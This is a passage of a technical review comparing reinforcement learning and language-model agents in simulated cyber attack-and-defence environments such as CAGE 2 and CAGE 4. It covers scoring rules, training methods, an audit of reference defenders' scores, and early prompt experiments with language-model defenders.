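# Language model agents compared with reinforcement learning agents in interactive cyber attack and defence

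## The environments, the two kinds of agent and the case for language models

Automated cyber defence is the study of software that responds to a network intrusion without waiting for a human operator. The software reads alerts, decides which machine to inspect, clean or rebuild, and repeats the process. Researchers also build automated attackers, mostly for defenders to practise against. Vyas, Hannay and colleagues (2023) review the field in *Automated Cyber Defence*. They call the practice environment an autonomous cyber operations gym, and distinguish simulated networks, which are programs that step from one state to the next, from emulated networks, which are groups of virtual machines.

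For most of the field's short history, the agents in these gyms learned by reinforcement learning (RL), which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. Since 2023 researchers have also used as agents large language models, the pretrained text generators behind chatbots, at first with little or no training on the task. The two kinds of agent choose their moves so differently that, to make sense of their scores, a reader needs to know the rules of the game and what each agent receives as input.

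### How the game runs

An interactive cyber environment models a network as a set of hosts (office computers, servers, factory machines) grouped into subnets, with firewalls that limit which subnet can reach which. Up to three parties act on it. The red agent attacks, the blue agent defends, and green agents simulate ordinary users, whose everyday work sometimes looks like an attack. At each time step, every agent picks an action from a fixed set, the simulator computes the consequences, and each agent gets an observation. The agent under test also gets a reward. The episode ends after a set number of steps, and the sum of the rewards is the agent's return.

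*On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) divides the attack in CAGE 2, one of the most widely used of these environments, into five stages. Red finds the hosts on a subnet, finds the services running on one host, exploits a weakness in a service to gain a foothold, escalates to root access (full control of the machine), and finally disrupts the machine's work, an action the simulator calls Impact. Meanwhile, Blue can plant decoy services that waste Red's time, Analyse a host to see its processes and files, Remove an intruder who has only a foothold, or Restore the host to a clean state. Restore works even against root access, but Blue loses points for using it.

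Blue does all this while seeing only part of the network's state. Kiely and colleagues write the game as a tuple ⟨I, S, A, O, T, R⟩. I is the list of agents. S is the set of true states of the network, meaning which hosts Red holds and with what level of access. A is the set of joint actions, with one choice per agent, and O is the set of possible observations. T gives the probability of each next state and its accompanying observations, given the current state and joint action. R gives each agent its reward. When Red follows a fixed script, its behaviour becomes part of T and a single decision-maker remains, which makes the game a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP).

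The problem is hard because Blue receives only elements of O, never of S. Some of this gap is deliberate. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of pitfalls in deep RL for security, a Red exploit in CAGE 2 has a 5% chance of leaving no mark on Blue's next observation. An observation with no sign of attack can therefore mean either that the network is clean or that a break-in went undetected. The standard observation also doesn't include the decoys that Blue has planted. A good defender has to keep a record from step to step, and this state tracking is one of the areas where RL agents and language models differ most.

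### The environments

The four CAGE Challenges are scored in a simulator called CybORG, the Cyber Operations Research Gym. The challenges are public competitions run by the Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP), a defence research partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group opened the first one in August 2021. CybORG's developers at first described it as a simulator with a matching emulator, but Nyberg and Johnson (2024), in *Structural Generalization in Autonomous Cyber Incident Response with Message-Passing Neural Networks*, report that the public release contains only the simulator and that work on the emulator has ended.

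CAGE 1 has one defender in a company network of 13 hosts, and the defender is the agent that the organisers score. *Ask the Expert* (2026) lists 54 actions for the defender. Two of them, Monitor and Sleep, which does nothing, apply to the whole network. The other 52 come from four commands that the defender can aim at any of the 13 hosts: Analyse, Remove, Restore, and Misinform, which sets up a decoy.

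CAGE 2, released in April 2022, keeps that network and splits Misinform into separate decoy types, which brings the menu to 145. The 13 hosts comprise five user machines, three enterprise servers, the defender's own machine, three operational hosts and the operational server that Red wants to reach. Red starts with root access on one user machine, and Blue can never evict it from there. Two scripted attackers do the work. B-line uses prior knowledge of the network to take the shortest path to the operational server, while Meander has no map and takes over each subnet host by host before it moves on. Episodes last 30, 50 or 100 steps, and the organisers ran 1,000 of them for each pairing of attacker and length. At every step Blue receives

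reward = −0.1 × (ordinary hosts under root − 1) − (servers under root) − (1 if Blue used Restore) − 10 × (1 if Impact succeeded).

The "− 1" in the first bracket subtracts the foothold that Red never loses. Blue can only lose points, so the best possible return is 0. The sizes of the penalties influence Blue's behaviour. For example, one Restore loses Blue as many points as leaving a user machine under Red's control for ten steps.

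The CAGE 2 simulator can run a green agent whose activity sets off false alarms, as *Beyond CAGE* (2022) describes, but Nyberg and Johnson point out that the official evaluation leaves it out. *CybORG++* (Emerson, Bates and colleagues, 2024) also reports faults in the code: a decoy that the program treated as a different one, penalties that only some kinds of exploit triggered reliably, and intrusions on certain hosts that were missing from Blue's observations. Its authors published a repaired version along with MiniCAGE, a rewrite that runs up to about 1,000 times faster when many copies run in parallel. Experiments on CAGE 2 can also use different versions of the task. One version gives Blue 52 input numbers and 145 actions, while the one in *SoK* gives it 78 inputs and 53 actions.

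CAGE 4 followed in February 2024, after a third challenge about drones. TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4* replaces the lone defender with a team of five, who share one score. The network has eight security zones, each with a randomly varying number of servers (1 to 6) and user hosts (3 to 10). Four defenders guard one zone each, the fifth guards the three headquarters zones, and nobody guards the contractor's zone, where Red begins. An episode lasts 500 steps, and actions now take time, with Analyse occupying an agent for two steps, Remove for three and Restore for five. Defenders observe only their own zones and can send each other 8-bit messages. The team loses points when green users cannot work, when they reach a compromised service, and when Red carries out an Impact. A failure that loses the team 1 point in a quiet phase can lose it 10 in an operational zone while that zone's mission is active.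 Two trained defenders for CAGE 4, KEEP and H-MARL Expert, have public code and weights and are the usual reference points.

CyberBattleSim, which Microsoft released in 2021, scores the attacker. *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents* (Kunz, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) uses the simulator's 10-node ToyCTF network, where the attacker can exploit a weakness on a machine it holds or on another machine, or connect to a new machine with credentials it has found. CyberBattleSim's documentation gives results for episodes of 1,500 steps, while Kunz and colleagues allowed up to 2,000. The original defender reimages machines at random. Kunz and colleagues added a trainable defender whose reward is the attacker's reward with the sign reversed, and deducted 5,000 points from it if network availability fell below 60%. Without such a rule, a defender could do well by taking the whole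 network offline.

NetSecGame, from the Czech Technical University in Prague, also scores the attacker. The attacker starts inside a small company network and must find particular data and move it to an outside server within a step limit. The attacker has five types of action: scan a network, find services, exploit a service, find data, and exfiltrate data.

Cyberwheel, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, scores the defender. It is distinguished by its size, since its networks can have a thousand hosts or more, while CAGE 2 is fixed at 13. The experimenter specifies the network and sets the episode length.

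### How a reinforcement learning agent learns its policy

An RL agent is a function, called the policy, that takes an observation and returns a probability for every available action. In these experiments the policy is a neural network that initially chooses actions more or less at random. Training adjusts the network to increase the expected return. Most algorithms discount later rewards by a factor γ per step. With γ = 0.99, the usual value in this literature, a penalty 100 steps from now counts for about 37% as much as the same penalty now.

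Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the commonest algorithm among the CAGE 2 entries, works in rounds. With the settings in *Ask the Expert*, the agent plays 2,048 steps under its current policy and stores them. A second network, the critic, predicts the return from each situation. The gap between what followed an action and what the critic predicted is that action's advantage, A. PPO then raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers the rest, going over the stored steps six times in batches of 128, after which it discards them and plays a fresh round. Let ρ be an action's new probability divided by its probability when the agent played it. PPO maximises the average of

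min( ρ × A, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) × A ),

where "clip" cuts ρ off at the two limits. An update earns no further credit for pushing a good action's probability more than 20% above its old value, and this keeps one lucky episode from wrecking the policy.

Q-learning takes another route. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return it can expect if it takes action a in situation s and plays well afterwards. After each step, with reward r and new situation s′, it corrects the estimate:

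Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ].

The bracket holds the surprise, α sets how strongly the agent reacts to it, and the maximum runs over all next actions a′. A table can hold these values when there are few situations. Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network. For CyberBattleSim, Kunz and colleagues cite cumulative rewards of around 270 for a Q-learning attacker and up to 430 for a deep Q-learning one.

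Many of an agent's possible actions are pointless or impossible at a given moment. An action mask sets their probability to zero before the agent chooses, so training wastes no steps on them. One of the CAGE 2 entries that Kiely and colleagues evaluated combined PPO with a mask. Kunz and colleagues instead let the agent choose invalid actions in CyberBattleSim. Such actions crash the original program, so their wrapper catches them and can penalise the agent, which then has to learn from the penalties which actions are invalid.

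Training these agents takes many games. *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (2026) trained each PPO defender for CAGE 2 on 2,500 games of 200 steps, or 500,000 steps in all. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) used 25,000 episodes of 100 steps, or 2.5 million steps, and repeated every training run 25 times. The whole study used about 1,478 processor days. Someone must also write the reward, and the policy learns whatever behaviour that reward favours. Bates and colleagues object that the usual hand-written formulas set arbitrary relative weights for unlike things, such as a lost server and a Restore.

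### How a language model agent runs

A basic language model agent is not trained in the environment. The model reads and writes text, so the experimenter builds one translator that turns observations into text and another that turns the model's replies into legal actions. CybORG's raw observation is a Python dictionary of nested, named fields, according to *Multi-Agent Actor-Critics in Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2024), so turning it into text is fairly natural.

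Castro, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, built such translators for CAGE 4. The fixed part of their prompt gives the model the role of a cybersecurity expert, defines each action, states the rules and shows sample answers. The rest changes each step and contains the agent's name, the mission phase, the last action and whether it worked, messages from fellow defenders, and a list of suspicious events. The researchers left out any mention of a game, a simulation or a reward. The model replies in a fixed format with an action and a reason, and a parser extracts the action. If parsing fails, the program logs an invalid action and the agent sleeps for that step.

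Action definitions matter for language model agents. When Castro and colleagues left Remove undefined, the model interpreted it as disconnecting the host from the network, but in CybORG it deletes malicious processes. An RL agent cannot make this mistake because it selects Remove by an index and learns its effect from the results.

Many language model agents use a loop called ReAct, short for reasoning and acting. The model writes a thought about its situation and then an action. The program carries out the action and appends the result to the transcript, which the model reads before writing its next thought. The transcript serves as a memory, but it grows at every step, so the model has more to read each time. Castro and colleagues point to an earlier attacker of this type in NetSecGame. Their own defender must also give a reason with each action. To save tokens, however, it receives only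 the fixed instructions and the current observation, so little beyond the last action carries over.

### One step of CAGE 2, both ways

A constructed example shows how the two kinds of agent differ. Enterprise1, one of the three enterprise servers, normally runs a remote-login service, a web server and a few Windows system processes. Suppose that at step 12 the simulator's monitoring detects a process on Enterprise1 that isn't one of these and has an open connection to a user machine.

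For the RL agent, a wrapper program reduces each host to two categories. Nyberg and Johnson explain that one category records the type of activity, judged from the ports in use, and the other records Red's level of access, judged from open connections and files. Each category takes two bits, so the 13 hosts are represented by 52 zeros and ones. Enterprise1 might be encoded as 1 1 1 0, meaning "exploit seen, access level unknown", without the name of the process. The policy network turns the 52 numbers into 145 probabilities, one for each possible action. The actions are Sleep, Monitor, and eleven commands (Analyse, Remove, Restore and eight decoys) for each of the 13 hosts. The network might assign 0.6 to "Remove, Enterprise1" and 0.3 to "Analyse, Enterprise1". The agent then takes the first action within milliseconds and records no reason.

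The language model would instead receive a few lines of text saying that the last action, Monitor, succeeded and that an unfamiliar process on Enterprise1 has a connection to a user machine. A sensible reply would name the action Analyse and the host Enterprise1, and explain that the process needs a closer look before anyone disrupts a server. The parser would match this reply to one of the same 145 entries. If the model wrote "Investigate" or named a host that does not exist, the agent would waste the step.

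Both moves are legal, and a cautious human analyst would probably choose Analyse, but in CAGE 2 it can be the worse one. Kiely and colleagues state that once Red has a foothold, its escalation to root never fails, and that Remove no longer works after that. If Red escalates while Blue is analysing, Blue must use Restore, which loses it 1 point, and it also loses 1 point for every step that Red holds the server. Using Remove on a false alarm loses no points, because the reward formula has no term for it. An RL agent can learn this over thousands of episodes, but a language model can't get it from the action definitions alone, and general security knowledge favours analysing first.

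### The argument for language models

Given that handicap, the reasons for trying language models are mostly unrelated to their scores. Castro and colleagues make three criticisms of RL and pair each with an advantage of pretrained models.

The first premise is that RL takes a lot of preparation, because someone must build a realistic gym and the agent must then train in it for a very long time. The processor days above support the point about training time. A pretrained model is ready to use, and Castro and colleagues count not having to develop a gym as an advantage. Some of the preparation remains, however, because they still used CybORG to compare three styles of prompt by their reward, and someone still had to write the translators. Some of the computing time also moves from training to play. In *Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making*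 (2025), a language model with 8 billion parameters took about 3.69 seconds for each new reply on a high-end server, compared with milliseconds for a PPO policy. TTCP gave CAGE 4 entrants three hours to play 100 episodes of 500 steps, or roughly a fifth of a second per step for the whole team. At 3.69 seconds per reply, a single reply at each step would take about 51 hours in total.

The second premise is that RL's choices are hard to explain. An operator can't tell from a list of 145 probabilities why a server went offline, whereas a language model writes its reason next to its action. But that reason may not be the actual cause of the choice, since it is more output from the same model and can be wrong. Castro and colleagues found cases in which the model attributed a message to the wrong fellow defender or altered the definition of an action. However, they could find those errors because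 the model had written its reasons down, and a vector policy leaves no such record of a misreading.

The third premise is that RL transfers poorly, either to new attackers or to new networks. For new networks, the difficulty is partly mechanical. Adding one host to CAGE 2 increases the standard encoding from 52 inputs to 56 and from 145 actions to 156, so the trained neural network no longer fits. A text prompt needs only one more line. Nyberg and Johnson found that agents with the vector encoding performed better than agents that read the network as a graph, but needed special training for each variant of the network. The graph agents, which were also trained by RL, could act on changed networks without further training. The premise therefore applies more to the usual vector design than to RL in general. The claim for language models is that pretraining has already covered many threats and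 networks. This makes it plausible that they would play well in an unfamiliar network, but only experiments can establish it.

None of the three premises concerns how well the agent defends. Someone could accept all of them and still choose the RL policy if the language model explained itself clearly but lost the operational server. The case for replacing RL needs a fourth premise, that the language model defends about as well as a trained policy, or better. Castro and colleagues themselves call it unfair to expect this of a general-purpose model in an environment designed for RL. The later sections test all four premises against the experiments.

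## Reinforcement learning defenders and what their scores measure

Judging whether a language model defends as well as a trained policy requires knowing how well trained policies do and what goes into their scores. The usual comparisons are the competition entries and the organisers' baselines for CAGE 2, and KEEP and H-MARL Expert for CAGE 4. A 2026 audit of CAGE 4 found that a good part of both KEEP's and H-MARL Expert's scores comes from an undocumented penalty and from chance.

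### The CAGE 2 yardsticks

The CAGE 2 organisers published four baselines, which *Beyond CAGE* reproduces: a PPO agent, a heuristic that only uses Restore, an agent that picks actions at random, and one that always sleeps. The table gives the mean return over many episodes for each baseline and for the winning entry, from a team registered as CardiffUniv. Each figure is the midpoint of the 95% interval that Kiely and colleagues report.

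| Defender | B-line, 30 steps | Meander, 30 steps | B-line, 100 steps | Meander, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning entry | −3.47 | −5.64 | −13.76 | −16.60 |
| PPO baseline | −8.75 | −7.31 | −30.19 | −22.21 |
| Restore-only heuristic | −58.33 | −44.29 | −184.34 | −192.63 |
| Random actions | −154.06 | −33.43 | −726.92 | −566.41 |
| Sleep | −218.65 | −39.31 | −1134.03 | −972.43 |

Papers most often quote the first column, which makes scores look easier to compare than they are. Because B-line heads straight for the operational server, an idle defender loses about 7 points a step. The heuristic prevents most of that loss. Its Restores can account for at most 30 of the 58 points it loses in 30 steps, so Red must also have held hosts for long stretches. Against Meander over the same 30 steps, the order changes, with the heuristic doing worse than the idle defender and random play beating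 both. Meander is slow, so in a short game a defender that keeps using Restore can lose more points than it would have lost to the intruder. A score of −40 can therefore be good or bad depending on the attacker and the length of the game, and a comparison that leaves out either one is hard to interpret.

The winner is what Kiely and colleagues call a hierarchical agent. It has several PPO policies, each trained against one attacker, and a selector that identifies the attacker and switches to the matching policy. This suits a competition that tests agents against the same scripted attackers that entrants could train against. *Beyond CAGE* describes the runner-up, which used no selector, as five ensembles totalling 37 PPO models that vote on each action. It matched the winner against B-line over 30 steps and beat it over 100. Across all the test conditions, the winner totalled −54.57 and the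 runner-up −57.14.

These totals leave little room for improvement. *Beyond CAGE* also trained a PPO agent with no false or missing alerts and with advance knowledge of the attacker, and it totalled −54.73. The ensembles beat it against B-line, so its score isn't a strict upper limit, but a language model on CAGE 2 is being compared with policies that perform nearly as well as this better-informed agent.

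Agents with similar scores can defend in quite different ways. The winner mostly analysed hosts and removed intruders before they could escalate. The entries just behind it covered the network in decoys, each of which takes Blue one step to set up and usually uses up at least two of Red's. Agents that use the same algorithm can also score very differently. The five entries that used a single PPO policy averaged anywhere from −4.60 to −12.49 against B-line over 30 steps, so a claim that a new agent "beats PPO" on CAGE 2 is ambiguous unless it specifies which PPO agent.

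### KEEP and H-MARL Expert

The organisers built CAGE 4 to test whether teams of RL agents could defend networks too large for one agent (Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues, 2025, *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*). Its scores are on a much larger scale than those in CAGE 2. A team that does nothing for all 500 steps averages −6592.68, and the best entry on the final leaderboard scored −113.81.

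KEEP comes from King, Bowman and Huang (2025), in *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Their complaint about the usual vector encoding is that the policy memorises which position in the list belongs to which host, so that merely renumbering the hosts can reduce it to the level of random play. KEEP receives the network as a graph instead. Each host is a node with a list of features, and an edge joins hosts that communicate. A graph neural network then recomputes every node's vector h from its surroundings:

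h′(v) = σ( W × [average of h over v and its neighbours] + b ).

W and b are learned weights, the same for every node, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. KEEP applies this step twice, so a host's vector includes information from hosts up to two edges away. A small network, also shared by all nodes, turns each vector into one number per available action, and the policy converts all these numbers together into probabilities. Ten hosts with four actions each give 40 numbers. Adding an eleventh host raises the total to 44 without changing the weights, though the agent may still perform worse on a network it never trained on. PPO trains the weights as usual.

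The plain design has a weakness: a host's vector has no information about problems three or more edges away. King and colleagues therefore also tested a variant that pools all the host vectors into one summary vector and attaches it to each host's vector, so that the policy can weigh cleaning one host against cleaning a distant one. KEEP scored −193.68 in the competition, and King and colleagues describe it as the best non-heuristic CAGE 4 policy.

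Singh, Rathbun and colleagues (2024), in *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense*, count between 92 and 242 actions for each CAGE 4 defender, too many for plain PPO to explore well when all five defenders share one reward. To build H-MARL Expert, they group these actions into classes, such as investigating hosts and recovering them, and train a separate PPO sub-policy for each class. At each decision, a master policy made of fixed rules drawn from security practice chooses the class of action, and the sub-policy for that class chooses the host. Each sub-policy learns only from the steps on which the master policy selected it. A variant, H-MARL Meta, learns the master policy as well, but H-MARL Expert did better in most of the experiments.

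Singh and colleagues also changed what the agents observe. CAGE 4 reports each alert only once, so their wrapper program keeps a history of alerts and deletes one only when a recovery action has dealt with the host. The recovery sub-policy then receives only the hosts with clear signs of compromise. Much of the state tracking in H-MARL Expert is therefore done by hand-written code, which passes its results to the neural networks. A language model that gets only the current observation lacks this help, so part of any gap between it and H-MARL Expert may come from the wrapper rather than the training.

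Its published score is −129.53, averaged over 100 episodes. Singh and colleagues estimate that about 60 points of the loss in each episode come from damage Red does in the contractor's undefended zone.

### The audit

Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, took the two defenders' public code and weights, fixed every software version, and recorded what the simulator actually executed at each step. They chose these two because no others can be checked. None of the four entries that finished above KEEP released code or weights.

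In the audit by Rice and colleagues, KEEP averaged −191.34 and H-MARL Expert −131.34 over four sets of random draws, and each published score lies inside the matching 95% interval. For the rest of the audit, they mostly used paired runs, in which every variant plays the same 100 episodes.

| Per episode | KEEP | H-MARL Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Published score | −193.68 | −129.53 |
| Reproduced score | −191.34 | −131.34 |
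| 95% interval of the reproduction | −202.61 to −180.07 | −140.61 to −122.08 |
| Paired run, standard attacker | −187.32 | −136.43 |
| Restores sent in that run | 77.46 | 37.20 |
| Paired run with the busy check off | −286.90 | −282.41 |
| Paired run, impact-focused attacker | −1115.65 | −842.76 |

### Dropped actions and the Restore charge

Most CAGE 4 actions last several steps, so according to the documentation, agents should wait for one to finish before starting another. The simulator doesn't enforce this. If a defender orders a Restore at step 10, which occupies it until step 14, and then orders an Analyse at step 12, the simulator discards the Analyse without an error and logs a Sleep for that step. It would also discard a second Restore ordered at step 12, but would still deduct one point from the team's score. The challenge's maintainers regard the discarding as intended behaviour.

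An agent can avoid the trap only if it can tell that it is busy, and the challenge's documented observation does not include that information. Both reference defenders get it through their own wrapper code and wait until the current action ends. To measure the effect of this check, Rice and colleagues switched it off without changing the trained weights. KEEP's loss grew by 99.58 points per episode, and the penalty for extra Restores accounts for all of that increase within the margin of error. H-MARL Expert's loss grew by 145.98 points, exactly the number of additional Restores it sent, while the simulator carried out the same actions at every step in all 100 episodes. A defender's loss can therefore grow by more than half without any change in how it defends the network. With both checks off, the two defenders would be 4.49 points apart instead of 50.89.

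The drop also affects the language model team of Castro and colleagues, because its prompt offers no Sleep action and the model keeps issuing commands while a decoy is still being set up.

Restores that do run also cost a point each, and this turns out to be a large part of the published scores. For KEEP against the standard attacker the sum is

77.46 Restores × 1 point = 77.46 points, and 77.46 ÷ 187.32 = 41.4% of the loss.

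Charges make up 27.3% of H-MARL Expert's score (37.20 ÷ 136.43). The two defenders' charges differ by 40.3 points, about four fifths of the gap between their scores. Rice and colleagues call this only an accounting split. If KEEP restored half as often, it would save about 39 points in charges but might lose more than that to intruders it left in place.

Both CAGE 2 and CAGE 4 penalise Restores, but the CAGE 4 documentation omits the penalty from its reward tables. Singh and colleagues mention it in their paper. An RL agent would learn to use Restores sparingly anyway, because the penalty is in the reward it trains on. Someone who writes a rule-based defender or a prompt from the documentation would not learn of it. This puts hand-written and language model defenders at a disadvantage that has little to do with their judgement about security.

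If Singh and colleagues' figure of 60 points for the contractor's undefended zone also holds in these runs, that zone and the charge together make up about 137 of KEEP's 187 points and 97 of H-MARL Expert's 136. This estimate is rough because the 60 comes from different experiments, but it suggests that the remainder, which a better defence could most directly reduce, is of similar size for both, at about 50 and 39 points.

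The drop can also mislead people who study human oversight of these agents. Rice and colleagues wrote a supervisory rule that reads the true state of the network and orders a Restore on a host that Red holds, at most once every 32 steps for each agent. KEEP's score fell by 12.8 points when the rule issued orders whether or not the agent was busy, and rose by 12.5 when it waited for the agent to be idle. The interval for the fall includes zero and the interval for the rise barely excludes it, but the interval for the 25.3-point difference between these two ways of delivering the same advice is far from zero.

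### Chance in the score

Both reference defenders sample each action from their policy's probabilities. The challenge's evaluation script fixes the random seed for generating the network but not for sampling actions, so scores are not exactly reproducible. Rice and colleagues ran the same two-episode command twice and got scores of −196.5 and −181.

They then measured how much this matters by replaying each of the 100 episodes with fresh draws. For KEEP the standard deviation between replays of the same episode was 59.39 points, while the standard deviation between episodes, once they had averaged out the draws, was 21.03. Squaring these gives the share of the variance that comes from the draws:

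59.39² ÷ (59.39² + 21.03²) = 3,527 ÷ 3,969 = 88.9%.

The interval around this share is wide, from 71.6% to 99.8%, and a few very uneven episodes account for much of that width. They have such a large effect because one different early action changes what Red and the green users do next, and the games then become increasingly different.

The combined standard deviation is about 63 points, so a mean over 100 episodes has a standard error of about 6.3. That is precise enough to distinguish KEEP from H-MARL Expert, but not first place on the leaderboard from second, which are 4.65 points apart, if those entries vary as much as KEEP does. Castro and colleagues used two episodes when they compared their language model team with KEEP. With the same standard deviation, a mean over two episodes would have a standard error of about 45 points.

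An agent's score also depends on how it chooses actions from its probabilities. KEEP scores −187.32 when it samples its actions and −552.22 on the same episodes when it always takes the most probable one. Published tables often omit which method was used.

Scores also vary by chance from one training run to another. The released KEEP trainer generates 25 episodes for each update, but its code passes only five of them to the learner, and every episode starts from the same network layout. Rice and colleagues gave each update fresh layouts, kept the five-episode limit, and trained KEEP from scratch three times, changing only the random seed. After 2,000 updates the runs scored −316.72, −218.71 and −189.97, and two of them were still improving. The 126.7-point spread is more than twice the gap between KEEP and H-MARL Expert. The released weights of H-MARL Expert clearly score better than those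 of KEEP, but ranking the two methods would require several training runs of each, and nobody has published that comparison.

### A different attacker

The standard attacker in CAGE 4 chooses its next action from a table of probabilities. When it has root on a host and hasn't yet scanned the surrounding subnet, it chooses further discovery half the time, Impact a quarter of the time and degrading services a quarter of the time. Only the last two directly reduce the defenders' score. Rice and colleagues changed these probabilities to 5%, 55% and 40%. They also made the attacker more likely to move on to exploitation and escalation, and to return to hosts it already held. They set the numbers by hand, without searching for a worst case, and gave the attacker no new abilities.

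KEEP's score fell to −1115.65 and H-MARL Expert's to −842.76, about six times their usual losses. Both are still far above the −6592.68 that an idle team scores against the milder standard attacker, and H-MARL Expert still ranks ahead of KEEP. Most of the extra loss is real damage, since the Restore penalty falls to 6.6% of KEEP's loss and 4.9% of H-MARL Expert's.

This result could mean that the trained policies overfitted to the attacker they practised against, or that an attacker who concentrates on the most heavily penalised actions will hurt any defender, however well it generalises. The audit can't fully separate these explanations. Further training against the new attacker helped KEEP by 26 to 109 points on average in three runs, but that is small beside a loss of over 1,100, which suggests that the second explanation is at least part of the answer. KEEP also faced eight other attackers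 from a red-teaming framework called Trident, and did better against seven of them than against the standard one. The leaderboard score therefore measures performance against one particular scripted attacker, and is neither a best case nor a worst case.

Against the harsher attacker, most of the apparent difference in how well KEEP and H-MARL Expert responded to orders came from H-MARL Expert's agents being busy more of the time. When the supervisory rule ignored whether agents were busy, it recovered 48.7% of the added loss for KEEP and only 14.0% for H-MARL Expert, and Rice and colleagues at first concluded that the hierarchical design was harder to direct. When the rule waited for idle agents, it recovered 67.3% for KEEP and 58.7% for H-MARL Expert, with overlapping intervals.

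### Precision and its criterion

Some papers report the precision of a defender's recovery actions as well as its reward. Precision is the share of those actions that hit the right target, so it depends on which actions the paper counts as correct.

Rice and colleagues measured the precision of KEEP's Restores in two ways. The first uses the true state of the network and counts a Restore as correct if Red was on the host just before the action completed, which gives a precision of 45.6%. The second uses the evidence available to the defender and counts a Restore as correct if an alert has named the host since its last cleaning, which gives 71.6% for the same Restores. KEEP runs about 77 Restores per episode, so about 35 are correct by the first measure and about 55 by the second.

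The evidence criterion is lenient because alerts accumulate. Green users set off false alarms, and a flag stays in place until someone recovers the host, even if Red has left. Against the standard attacker, 38.0% of the host-steps in a supervised run of KEEP carried a flag, and Red was present on only 28.5% of those. Rice and colleagues note that their reconstruction may slightly overstate the evidence figure because it counts traces of the agent's own last action. KEEP's stricter score of 45.6% is more than twice what chance would give, since Red is present on only 18.9% of the host-steps that the defenders could restore.

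Higher precision does not always bring a higher score, even when the criterion stays the same. The supervisory rule, run without any limit on how often it could act, reached 65.2% on the true-state criterion. It still scored 332.97 points below KEEP, because it sent about 400 Restores per episode and was penalised for all of them, though only about 74 ran. When the rule waited for idle agents, the network actions were identical and the difference from KEEP shrank to 5.5 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

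Rice and colleagues made such a mistake in their own first attempt. They read the true state after the Restore had finished, when Red was already gone, so every successful Restore counted as an error and KEEP's precision came out at a fraction of a percent. The paper on ACDZero, a defender that searches ahead through possible moves, reports a precision of 61% for KEEP and 71% for ACDZero but doesn't define a correct recovery. KEEP's precision can be 45.6% or 71.6% depending on that definition, so the two reported figures don't establish which agent recovers hosts better.

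### What a comparable score must disclose

Rice and colleagues read five published tables that report scores on CAGE 4, including the leaderboard itself, and found none that gave enough detail to make its numbers comparable with another table's. They ask authors to state five things:

1. which weights and which version of the code produced the score, and whether the weights are the released ones or a retraining;
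2. whether the agent draws its actions or takes the most probable one, the seeds for both the environment and the policy, the number of episodes, and what the reported spread is a spread over;
3. what the authors scored, by what rule and on which scenario, and for a precision, against what truth;
4. which attacker the defender faced;
5. whether action counts refer to orders given or to actions executed, how many Restores the agent sent and how many ran, and whether every action went through the part of the simulator that applies the charge.

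Most of these would take an author a sentence each, and the published tables show why they matter. The ACDZero paper reports a standard deviation of 21.07 for KEEP, about a third of what Rice and colleagues measured over the same number of episodes, and doesn't explain the difference. The paper on HC-MARL, another hierarchical defender, compares its team of seven agents with teams of five and uses the weaker Meta version of H-MARL. The CAGE 2 leaderboard was better documented: the organisers published the seed and a 95% interval for each entry.

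The audit covers CAGE 4 and two defenders, so its findings may not apply to other simulators. The silent drop can't occur in CAGE 2 because every action there finishes within one step. But Emerson and colleagues had already found that CAGE 2's rewards and observations were unreliable in other ways. Nobody has yet checked whether the silent drop occurs in Cyberwheel.

The choice of reference defenders also limits what a comparison on CAGE 4 can establish. KEEP placed fifth of fourteen on the final leaderboard, nearly 80 points behind the leader. H-MARL Expert, which its developers released after the competition, would have placed third. A language model that matched KEEP would perform as well as a solid entry to a 2024 competition, but no one could test it against the winner under the same conditions.

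## Language models as defenders, against trained policies

Castro and colleagues made the first comparison of this kind on CAGE 4, and their language models finished far behind KEEP. In a 2026 experiment on Cyberwheel, the best language models beat a trained baseline by a wide margin. Much of the disagreement between the two results comes from differences in what the models could see, which actions they could take and what the researchers measured.

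### One byte per message

CAGE 4 lets each defender broadcast eight bits per step, and entrants decide what the bits mean. KEEP's competition entry did not use the bits. Castro and colleagues wanted language models and RL agents to work in one team, so they designed a code that both could use.

The first five bits stand for the five defenders, numbered 0 to 4. A defender sets bit j to 1 if it has seen malicious activity coming from the network that defender j guards. The next two bits describe the worst thing the sender has found in its own network: 00 for nothing, 01 for a scan or a remote exploit, 10 for an intruder with user access and 11 for an intruder with administrator access. The last bit is 1 while the sender waits for an action to finish. Suppose defender 1 has traced suspicious connections to defender 3's network, has found an intruder with user access on one of its own hosts,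 and is waiting for a Remove action to finish. It broadcasts 0 0 0 1 0 1 0 1.

An RL agent receives these bits as extra inputs and learns during training how much weight to give them. The language model receives them as a list of binary arrays in its text observation and has to decode them again at every step. The observation also gives the status of the model's last action as true, false, unknown or in progress.

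### Choosing the prompt and the model

To choose a prompt, Castro and colleagues gave one of the five positions to a language model and left the other four to CAGE 4's default defender. They tried three OpenAI models with three styles of prompt: instructions only, instructions with sample answers, and a prompt that also assigns the role of a cybersecurity expert. The average returns were:

| Model | Instructions only | Sample answers | Expert role |
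|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −4620 | −4349.5 | −4307 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −2888 | −3219 | −3810 |
| o1-mini | −3890.5 | −3243.5 | −3022 |

They settled on the expert role with sample answers, but the three styles' average scores across the three models are within 200 points of each other. For GPT-4o-mini the order is reversed, and the expert role did worst by 922 points. GPT-4o-mini later played all five positions in the main comparison, possibly with its worst prompt. It's hard to be sure, because these averages probably rest on two episodes each, like the rest of the study.

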